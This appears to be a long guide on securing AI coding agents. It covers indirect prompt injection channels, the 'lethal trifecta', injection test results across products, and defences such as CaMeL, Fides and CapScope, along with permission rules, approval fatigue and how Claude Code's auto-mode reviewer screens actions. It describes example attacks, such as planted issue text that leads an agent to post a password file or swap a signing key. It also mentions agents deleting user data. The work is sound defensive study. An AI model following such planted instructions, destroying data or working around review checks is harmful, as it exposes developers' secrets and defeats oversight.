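A repository often contains the code that creates a database but not the customer records inside it. If an agent runs a script that deletes a column of booking dates, Git can restore the old script but not the dates. Git commands can also destroy work, for example by discarding uncommitted edits. Before such a command runs, Claude Code's automated check now looks at the repository's status to see what would be lost.

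## Prompt injection and designs that limit it

The agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS were working on tasks their users had given them. In a prompt injection, an attacker redirects the agent by planting text that the model mistakes for instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer, because the agent already has it.

Researchers call a prompt injection direct when the user types text meant to override higher-ranked instructions, such as the system prompt, and indirect when the text arrives in other material the model reads. Indirect injection is the main danger for coding agents, because the user is the victim and may never see the injected text.

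### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form became part of a database command. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data, only role labels that influence its behavior but don't guarantee it.

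An agent needs to follow some of the instructions in the material it reads. A README file explains how to run the tests, a compiler error may suggest adding a missing import, and the user may have asked the agent to do what an issue describes. The model has to identify which instructions serve the user's request.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix issue 42, a report that a calendar reads dates with the month first. Below the report, a stranger has added text asking coding agents to post the contents of a password file as a public comment. If the model treats this text as data, its next tool call opens `dates.py`, but if it treats the text as an instruction, the call opens the password file. Both are valid `read_file` calls, and the operating system allows both because the developer's account can read both files.

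### Channels in software work

Coding agents read text from many people whom the developer has never met:

| Channel | What the agent reads | Who may be able to plant text |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Code comments, README files, project notes such as AGENTS.md | Any contributor, or the author of a library that the project includes |
| Issues | Problem reports and the comments below them | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
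| Pull requests (changes that someone proposes for a project) | The description, the changed files and the discussion | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
| Logs and error reports | Messages recorded by a running program | Anyone whose input the program records |
| Web pages | Documentation and forum answers | The site's owner and the people who post there |
| Other tool results | Test output, emails, documents | Whoever wrote the underlying content |

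Two disclosures from 2026 involved email and error reports. In the email case, the security company PromptArmor found that a message from an outsider could make Codex leak data from services the user had connected. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April, and OpenAI has fixed it.

The other concerned Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet Security, which specializes in protecting agents, found that instructions planted in an error report could make a coding agent run an attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent this. Muncaster mentions no fix from Sentry. Tenet advised companies to check which of their connected tools return untrusted data, and what would stop that data from causing an agent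 to run a command.

### When an injection can steal data

An attacker can steal data through an agent if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *The Shorthand Guide to Everything Agentic Security*. In the example, the stranger's passage is the untrusted content, the password file is the private data and the public comment is the means of sending information out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing.

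From the start, a coding agent can often use credentials in the developer's account, read other people's text in the project, and send data to another machine through routine steps such as publishing code or requesting a web page.

Even with the outward channel closed, an attacker can get an agent to weaken the code it edits, and the company may then release that code. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example in which text planted in test output leads an agent to replace an application's signing key with the attacker's. The attacker could then forge logins without stealing anything from the developer's machine. The edit changes an ordinary source file, so a rule against touching password files would not catch it.

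### The Trajectory Labs test

The most favorable evidence on prompt injection comes from a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic commissioned and published. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect injections and ran each 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

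| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code, without the added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode and Auto-review use a second model, or a second call to the same model, to check proposed actions. Without Auto-review, about 137 of the 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. With it, 42 did, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode helps.

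The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic, which commissioned and published it, competes with OpenAI. Trajectory Labs did keep the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune its products to them. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. A determined attacker would adjust the attack to the current model and try again.

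The absence of successful attacks also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could be up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario resemble each other. If we count only the 72 scenarios, attacks could succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, and it lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. This matters because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, so the 5.83% may no longer apply.

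### Results from OpenAI and from other tests

OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review are better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, mostly because the reviewer rated the missed cases as not serious enough to block. This test measured whether the reviewer denied harmful requests, while Trajectory Labs measured whether whole attacks worked. Auto-review sees only actions that would leave the sandbox, so it can't stop an attack that succeeds inside the sandbox.

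A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with several AI companies and government institutes, gives a broader picture, though of older models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, with text planted in places such as code comments and pull requests. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it in its final reply, since users often read only that reply.

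Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a less informed attacker could expect lower rates. But successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end, which suggests the participants had not run out of working attacks.

Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which AI companies now use for new models. The usual score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

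| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for Claude models come from Anthropic's tests, as reported by The Decoder. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, so comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between them. Both companies' figures show fast progress. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark.

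The success rate of prompt injection can depend heavily on the number of attempts and the type of task. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

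Issues may be harder to defend than other channels. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarizes a July 2026 study in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave malicious issues to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Overall, 66.5% got past every safeguard, and for Codex Desktop the share was 79.2%. None of the rejections came from the harnesses' own defenses. These results contrast with the zeros from Trajectory Labs, but the tasks differ. When a developer tells an agent to resolve an issue, the issue describes the job. A harmful change presented as part of that job doesn't obviously conflict with the user's request, so the model has less reason to reject it.

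### Training models to rank instructions

Models learn to rank instructions by source, and this ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks above the user's request, and tool results have no authority. Training presents the model with conflicts between these levels and rewards it for following the higher one.

Training of this kind needs a large supply of good attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to produce them, alongside a group of defending models. GPT‑Red earned a reward when it caused a real failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. The second condition matters because a model could resist attacks by refusing to read anything, but it would then be useless.

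On a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. A model can therefore look safer in tests with human attackers than it would be against an automated attacker.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and checked separately that the model didn't refuse too many legitimate requests. The main drawback was the computing power required, which was on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest training runs after a model's initial training.

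A model that resists one attacker may not resist another. GPT-5.6 Sol had this training and still failed 19.03% of the time in the Trajectory Labs test with Full Access. GPT-6 Astra, which had more of it, resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal test. If attempts were independent, its 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan's attacks achieved 8.5%.

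### Screening tool results

A harness or model provider can also check text before the model acts on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector examines web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to take over the model. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the context window. The model still receives the text, so a false alarm doesn't have to stop the task. A stricter filter could remove suspicious passages, but it might also remove a legitimate security report or the project's own setup instructions.

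Anthropic has published results for auto mode as a whole, but no separate success rate for this detector. It stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that auto mode's action classifier uses. Screening has a poor record more broadly. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defense have defeated published filters, including some for which no successful attacks had been reported.

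### Separating planning from reading

Training and screening both depend on a model's judgment about text. Another approach is to choose the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models:

- **The planner** sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
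- **The reader** extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the date repair, the plan might look like this:

```python
issue = get_issue("example/calendar", 42)
order = reader(issue, choose_from=["day first", "month first"])
set_date_order("dates.py", order)
```

A planted passage in the issue could make the reader return the wrong order, which would cause a bug in the application. But it could not add a step that opens the password file, because the plan was complete before the reader processed the issue. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks those records before every tool call.

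On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. CaMeL typically used almost three times as many tokens. Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents, not coding.

This design is difficult to apply to coding. In the date repair, the agent identified the error from a test result and found the faulty line by reading the file. A planner that can't see either would have to plan for every possible error or leave the real decisions to the reader. If the planner makes a new plan after each result, text from those results can influence the plan again.

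### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control relaxes this separation. The agent may read untrusted text, but the harness labels every piece of data and uses the labels to limit what happens next. Fides, which Costa and colleagues described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks two properties. Integrity, I, is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. Confidentiality, C, is 1 for private data and 0 for public data. If the agent combines x and y into a new value z, the labels follow two rules:

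I(z) = min(I(x), I(y))  
C(z) = max(C(x), C(y))

The result is therefore untrusted if either input was untrusted, and private if either was private. The harness can then apply fixed policies, such as refusing to send private data (C = 1) to a public address or refusing to run a consequential command that depends on untrusted data (I = 0).

In the example, the public issue has I = 0 and C = 0, while the developer's password file has I = 1 and C = 1. Anything the agent writes using both has I = 0 and C = 1. The harness blocks the public comment even if the model follows the injected instructions.

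Because labels spread, everything the agent produces after reading one issue may count as untrusted, including the correct repair. A strict policy would then block the job the user asked for. Fides reduces this problem by keeping some untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. Costa and colleagues showed that Fides could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees. As with CaMeL, though, those tasks are easier to separate into data and decisions than a software repair is.

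### Explicit capabilities: CapScope

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a system for coding agents, on the Pi harness. CapScope replaces ambient authority with a list of capabilities, each of which permits one kind of action on certain targets. The model can read anything its tools return, but the harness blocks any call that the list doesn't cover.

A capability is a pair (e, φ), where e is the kind of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies in a given folder. If Σ is the set of capabilities that an agent holds, the harness allows a call of kind e with arguments a only if

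(e, φ) ∈ Σ and φ(a) is true for some φ

The harness fills the list of capabilities before the agent reads any file. A separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes the capabilities the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as an upper limit. The main agent can give a sub-agent only capabilities within that limit.

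For the date repair, one sub-agent could run `pytest` but change nothing, while another could edit `dates.py`. If the test output contains a planted instruction to change the source code, the sub-agent that reads it can't carry it out. A single list for the whole task would have to allow source code edits, because the task requires them.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted the same kind of request in five places: a README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment and test output. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per arrangement.

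| Arrangement | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permitted actions for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

CapScope did not make the model, qwen3.5-flash, harder to fool. The model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness blocked nearly all of these attempts. The fixed list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks used ordinary project operations instead of obviously dangerous ones.

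All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to capabilities that were broader than necessary and to planted text that influenced how the main agent described a subtask.

CapScope took more than twice as long on average as ambient authority, partly because the model repeated calls that the harness had refused. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit. CapScope's median time was lower than its average, at 208 seconds. Two of the seven failed repairs failed because the initial list omitted permission to edit the faulty file. A user could have approved the missing permission, but the experiment allowed no human approval.

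These results come from one model and very short tasks. Predicting the necessary permissions from file names would be much harder on a large redesign. CapScope also can't control what an approved command does. For example, `pytest` executes the project's own code, which may be malicious, so the command still needs a sandbox. Some search commands can also read outside the permitted folders, so CapScope alone does not keep data secret.

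### Better models or enforced limits

Anthropic's developers have become confident that models can largely solve prompt injection. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, said before the Trajectory Labs results appeared that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The rapid fall in attack success rates supports their view, and a model that recognizes an attack can protect the user without anyone having to write a list of permissions. OpenAI was more pessimistic in December 2025, saying that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

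Willison accepts that Claude Code's auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent tests and prefers to keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognize a malicious package if installing it looks like a normal part of running the tests. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode. Willison says this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no cloud credentials.

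Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, but they do not expect a reviewing model to provide guarantees. Prompt injection differs from an ordinary reliability problem because attackers choose the input. A model that fails once in a thousand typical attacks may fail every time on a particular attack, and an attacker who finds that attack can use it against every developer with the same product.

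The argument for enforced limits is stronger where a single failure would be serious, because they work even if the model is fooled. But they cannot replace the model's judgment, because an agent with permission to edit `dates.py` can still make a harmful change there. For a public project on a machine without credentials, a model that resists injection and a review of the finished change may be enough. An agent that reads strangers' issues should not also have a token for the production database, however well its model scores on injection tests.

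## Permission rules and human approval

Before a tool call runs, the harness allows it, refuses it or asks the user. A permission rule decides a whole class of calls in advance, while an approval prompt asks a person about a single call. Rules still apply when planted text has misled the model, but they help only if they cover the dangerous action, and prompts help only if the person reads them.

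### What a rule can cover

| Property of the call | Example of a rule | A harness with such rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tool type | Allow file edits, but ask about shell commands | Gemini CLI |
| Path | Ask before any access outside the project folder | OpenCode |
| Command prefix (the first words of a command) | Allow `git status` | Codex |
| Network host | Allow connections to github.com | Codex |
| Session mode | Refuse all edits while the agent is planning | Gemini CLI |

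Harnesses also differ in how long an approval lasts. In the design Wang and colleagues describe, approving the first file edit covers all edits for the rest of the session, since edits are easy to reverse. An approval for a shell command, a skill or an MCP tool can last for the whole project, but it covers only that command prefix, skill or tool.

Two rules can apply to the same call, so the harness needs an order of precedence. Suppose a user has written these rules:

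```
git *          ask
git status*    allow
```

OpenCode follows the last rule that matches, so it would run `git status` without asking. If the user swapped the two lines, it would ask. A harness that followed the most restrictive matching rule would ask in either order. This approach is safer if the list contains a mistake, but it leaves no way to write an exception to a broad rule.

OpenCode also reads its rules in layers, starting with built-in defaults, then the user's configuration, and finally rules added during the session, so a rule added during the session can override the configuration file.

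### Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Pi

Codex keeps its command rules in files written in Starlark, a small language that resembles Python. Barbaste and colleagues give an example much like this one:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = [["git", "status", "--short"]],
    not_match = [["git", "push"]],
)
```

The decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. The `match` and `not_match` lines are built-in test cases, which specify here that the rule should apply to `git status --short` but not to `git push`. Codex checks them when it loads the file, which exposes a mistyped pattern before any agent depends on it. But the tests cover only which commands the rule matches, not what those commands do, so a rule that allowed every Python program could pass its tests.

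OpenCode parses each shell command. If the command handles files, OpenCode works out which paths it names and asks the user if any lies outside the project. When a user chooses "always allow", OpenCode looks up the command in a list of about 130 entries, which a language model generated, to decide how many of its leading words a later command must match. For Git it is two, so always allowing one commit permits later commits (`git commit *`) but no other Git commands. The scope of these grants matters mostly to users who have tightened the rules, because OpenCode's defaults allow nearly everything inside the project.

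Gemini CLI puts a choice of four modes on top of its rules:

| Mode | File edits | Shell commands | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Refused | Refused | Reading the project and proposing a plan |
| Default | Ask | Ask | Ordinary work |
| Auto-edit | Allowed | Ask | Fast work on local code |
| YOLO | Allowed | Allowed | Automated scripts |

Codex, Claude Code and Mistral Vibe now also have a read-only planning mode. Harnesses differ more in their most permissive modes. Hermes, for example, blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as formatting a disk, even when the user has turned off its other checks.

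By default, Pi runs its tools with the user's full permissions and without approval prompts. According to its documentation, a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". However, Pi loads a project's extensions and skills only from folders the user trusts. A programmer can also add approval prompts through an extension, and the example included with Pi is about 80 lines long.

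Pi's argument is sound for someone who runs Pi on an isolated machine. For anyone else, even an imperfect check could stop an honest mistake, such as a misjudged deletion. But there is good reason not to treat these checks as a firm barrier. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories on command-approval checks from July 2025 to October 2026, 58 in ten mainstream products and 113 in the open-source agent OpenClaw.

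### Three requests

Suppose an agent working on the calendar application proposes three commands:

| Command | What it runs |
|---|---|
| `git status` | A Git command that lists changed files |
| `pytest` | The project's tests and all the code they load |
| `python convert_dates.py` | Whatever the script contains |

With default settings, OpenCode and Pi would run all three commands, and Gemini CLI would ask before running any of them. A user who wants to treat the commands differently has to write rules.

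**Showing the repository's status.** Wang and colleagues use `git status` as their example of a needless approval prompt, and a rule can safely allow it. The rule should allow only this subcommand, not all of Git, because other Git commands publish code or discard uncommitted edits.

The model may also join several commands in one line. For example, `git status && pytest` runs the tests if the first command succeeds. If the line consists of commands c₁ to cₚ, the harness that Wang and colleagues describe allows it only if

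head(cᵢ) ∈ W for every i from 1 to p

where head(cᵢ) is the prefix of command i and W is the list of allowed prefixes. This line would need both `git status` and `pytest` on the list. Otherwise the harness has a model look for signs of an attack and then normally asks the user.

A rule that allows `pytest` is broader than it looks, because tests are programs. If the agent can also edit files without asking, it can write new code and run it without approval. Developers often want this because an agent that has to wait for approval after every edit is much less useful, but the rule doesn't limit what the new code does.

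An interpreter such as Python runs whatever program it is given, and that program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` therefore permits nearly anything the developer's account can do. Adding a rule that forbids the shell's delete command achieves little, since a Python program can delete the same files without it.

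A rule that allows only `python convert_dates.py` is narrower, but it matches the script's name, so it still lets the script run after the agent edits it. Outside a sandbox, the safest choice is to read the script and approve a single run.

Many developers grant the broader permission anyway. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node (which runs JavaScript), and calls these essentially equivalent to allowing any command. It's unclear whether the 43% refers to all active users or only to those with a rule, but even in the second case, about a fifth of active users had an interpreter rule. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, so these commands still go to its reviewer model.

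### How people answer approval prompts

If no rule allows or blocks a call, the user decides. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone doesn't show that, because most requests are probably safe and deserve approval. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This comparison is loose, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

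How often users avoid prompts is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

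| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

About three quarters of participants said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But the number of prompts tires them, and one interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

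Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the code does not replace reading the approval prompts, because some actions, such as a command that reads a password file, may leave no trace in the finished code.

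Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained just by heavy users hearing about more incidents and approving more requests. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list the changed lines, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions, including destructive commands, without close review.

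Both surveys relied on volunteers who described their own behavior. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true rates of inattention may be higher.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

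The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The overlap follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

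The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database, but people who know they are being evaluated may try harder. The decline may be due to fatigue or to a difference between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

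Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't report how often auto mode or the testers refused safe commands in this study, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Still, a gap of 800 commands to 6 is too large to dismiss easily on these grounds. The study is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones, but weak evidence of how often working developers miss them.

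People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and similar tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

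| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows routine actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person sets standing rules beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The model referred all seven excessive actions to the person, so the second row measures human judgment too. These participants saw a plain description of each action instead of a shell command, and never more than 18 prompts. Clearer wording and fewer prompts may explain why they stopped so much more than Anthropic's testers did. But the tasks and kinds of harm also differed, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered.

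Standing rules gave the weakest protection because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions, whereas people who decided on every action approved 40%. Yan recruited some participants for the rules group alone, so assignment to groups was not fully random. The result should still concern anyone designing a harness that offers "ask" as the cautious choice.

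### When fewer prompts are safer

Each action that needs approval uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a policy that asks for approval more often can therefore let more harm through. The argument is based on a model of reviewers who tire, not on a study of people.

Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a harness uses rules to allow most commands, and the rules wrongly allow a share q of the dangerous ones. A person sees the remaining 1 − q and stops a share *a* of them. If the harness instead asked about everything, the tired reviewer would stop a smaller share, *b*. Using rules is safer if

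(1 − q)a > b, or q < 1 − b/a

With a = 0.17 and b = 0.05, the limit is about 0.71. If fatigue caused the whole decline, the rules could miss 70% of dangerous commands and still do slightly better than a long run of prompts. The limit is this high mainly because the late prompts achieved so little. Even if the rules missed nothing, the person would stop only 17% of the dangerous commands.

A harness could ask for approval less often by learning from the user's past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may only have been tired or facing a deadline. A harness that learned from such approvals would grant lasting permission for actions the user had not considered carefully.

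Users may then find those permissions hard to take back. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, to withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. Across the products, users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner also examined 21 proposed permission systems, none of which fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

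Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Refusing a tool call blocks that call, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. The harness that Wang and colleagues describe handles this better than a yes-or-no prompt. The user can approve once or for the whole project, stop the task, or explain what the agent should do instead.

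### Testing whether a permission is needed

Harness makers could also reduce approval prompts by working out which permissions a task needs before asking anyone to approve them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the permissions that instruction files such as AGENTS.md request, some of which an attacker may have planted.

Aletheia works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the instruction file into a list of permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one host.
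2. An agent carries out a coding task in a sandbox that grants all of them.
3. The agent repeats the task from the same starting point, once for each permission, with that permission removed. The instruction file stays the same.
4. Aletheia runs the same functional tests on every result.

A permission p counts as unnecessary if

Pass(Y) and Pass(Y₋ₚ) and A₋ₚ ⊊ A

where Y and Y₋ₚ are the programs produced with and without p, and A and A₋ₚ are the sets of actions the sandbox allowed in each case. The last condition requires that removing p actually took something away. If the file also requests access to a whole folder, for example, removing permission to read one document inside it changes nothing. A file with n permissions needs n + 1 runs.

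Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the malicious files and three of the harmless ones (3.5%). Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, so the check is cheap enough to run whenever an instruction file changes.

These results come from one model, GPT-5.5, and one very small task, renaming a Python function. Most unusual permissions are unnecessary for a rename, which makes attacks easy to spot. Aletheia could flag a legitimate file that explains how to publish a release, because the file may need network access and a rename does not. A project would therefore need test tasks that cover its real work. Removing permissions one at a time also can't show that several are unnecessary together, because the agent may work without either of two editing tools but not without both.

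## Approval by a second model

Fixed rules can't be used to judge whether a command suits the task, and people who could judge this often stop reading the approval prompts. Some harnesses therefore send proposed actions to a second model, the reviewer, for approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a program built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine ones and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version, auto mode for Claude Code, in March 2026.

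### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out a fixed order for each action:

1. The user's permission rules apply first, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project go ahead without review, with exceptions such as changes to certain protected files.
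3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and new sub-agents.

In the calendar project, the agent could edit `dates.py` without review, but `python convert_dates.py` would go to the reviewer. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge a command by what it does, even if it looks harmless. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the reviewer should judge the script's contents, whereas a permission rule matches only the script's name.

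The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass, but if the filter flags one, the model rereads the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse nearly all of the cached text from the first.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Providing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had clearly asked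 for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If a command contains a job number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. The reviewer now also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code's equivalent of AGENTS.md. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers do the review instead of Claude Code, and their built-in rules can differ from Claude Code's.

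The rules themselves are written in ordinary language. Anthropic ranks them in four levels:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action even if the user asks for it |
| Soft deny | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request covers it |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny |
| Explicit request | Overrides a remaining soft deny if the user described this exact action |

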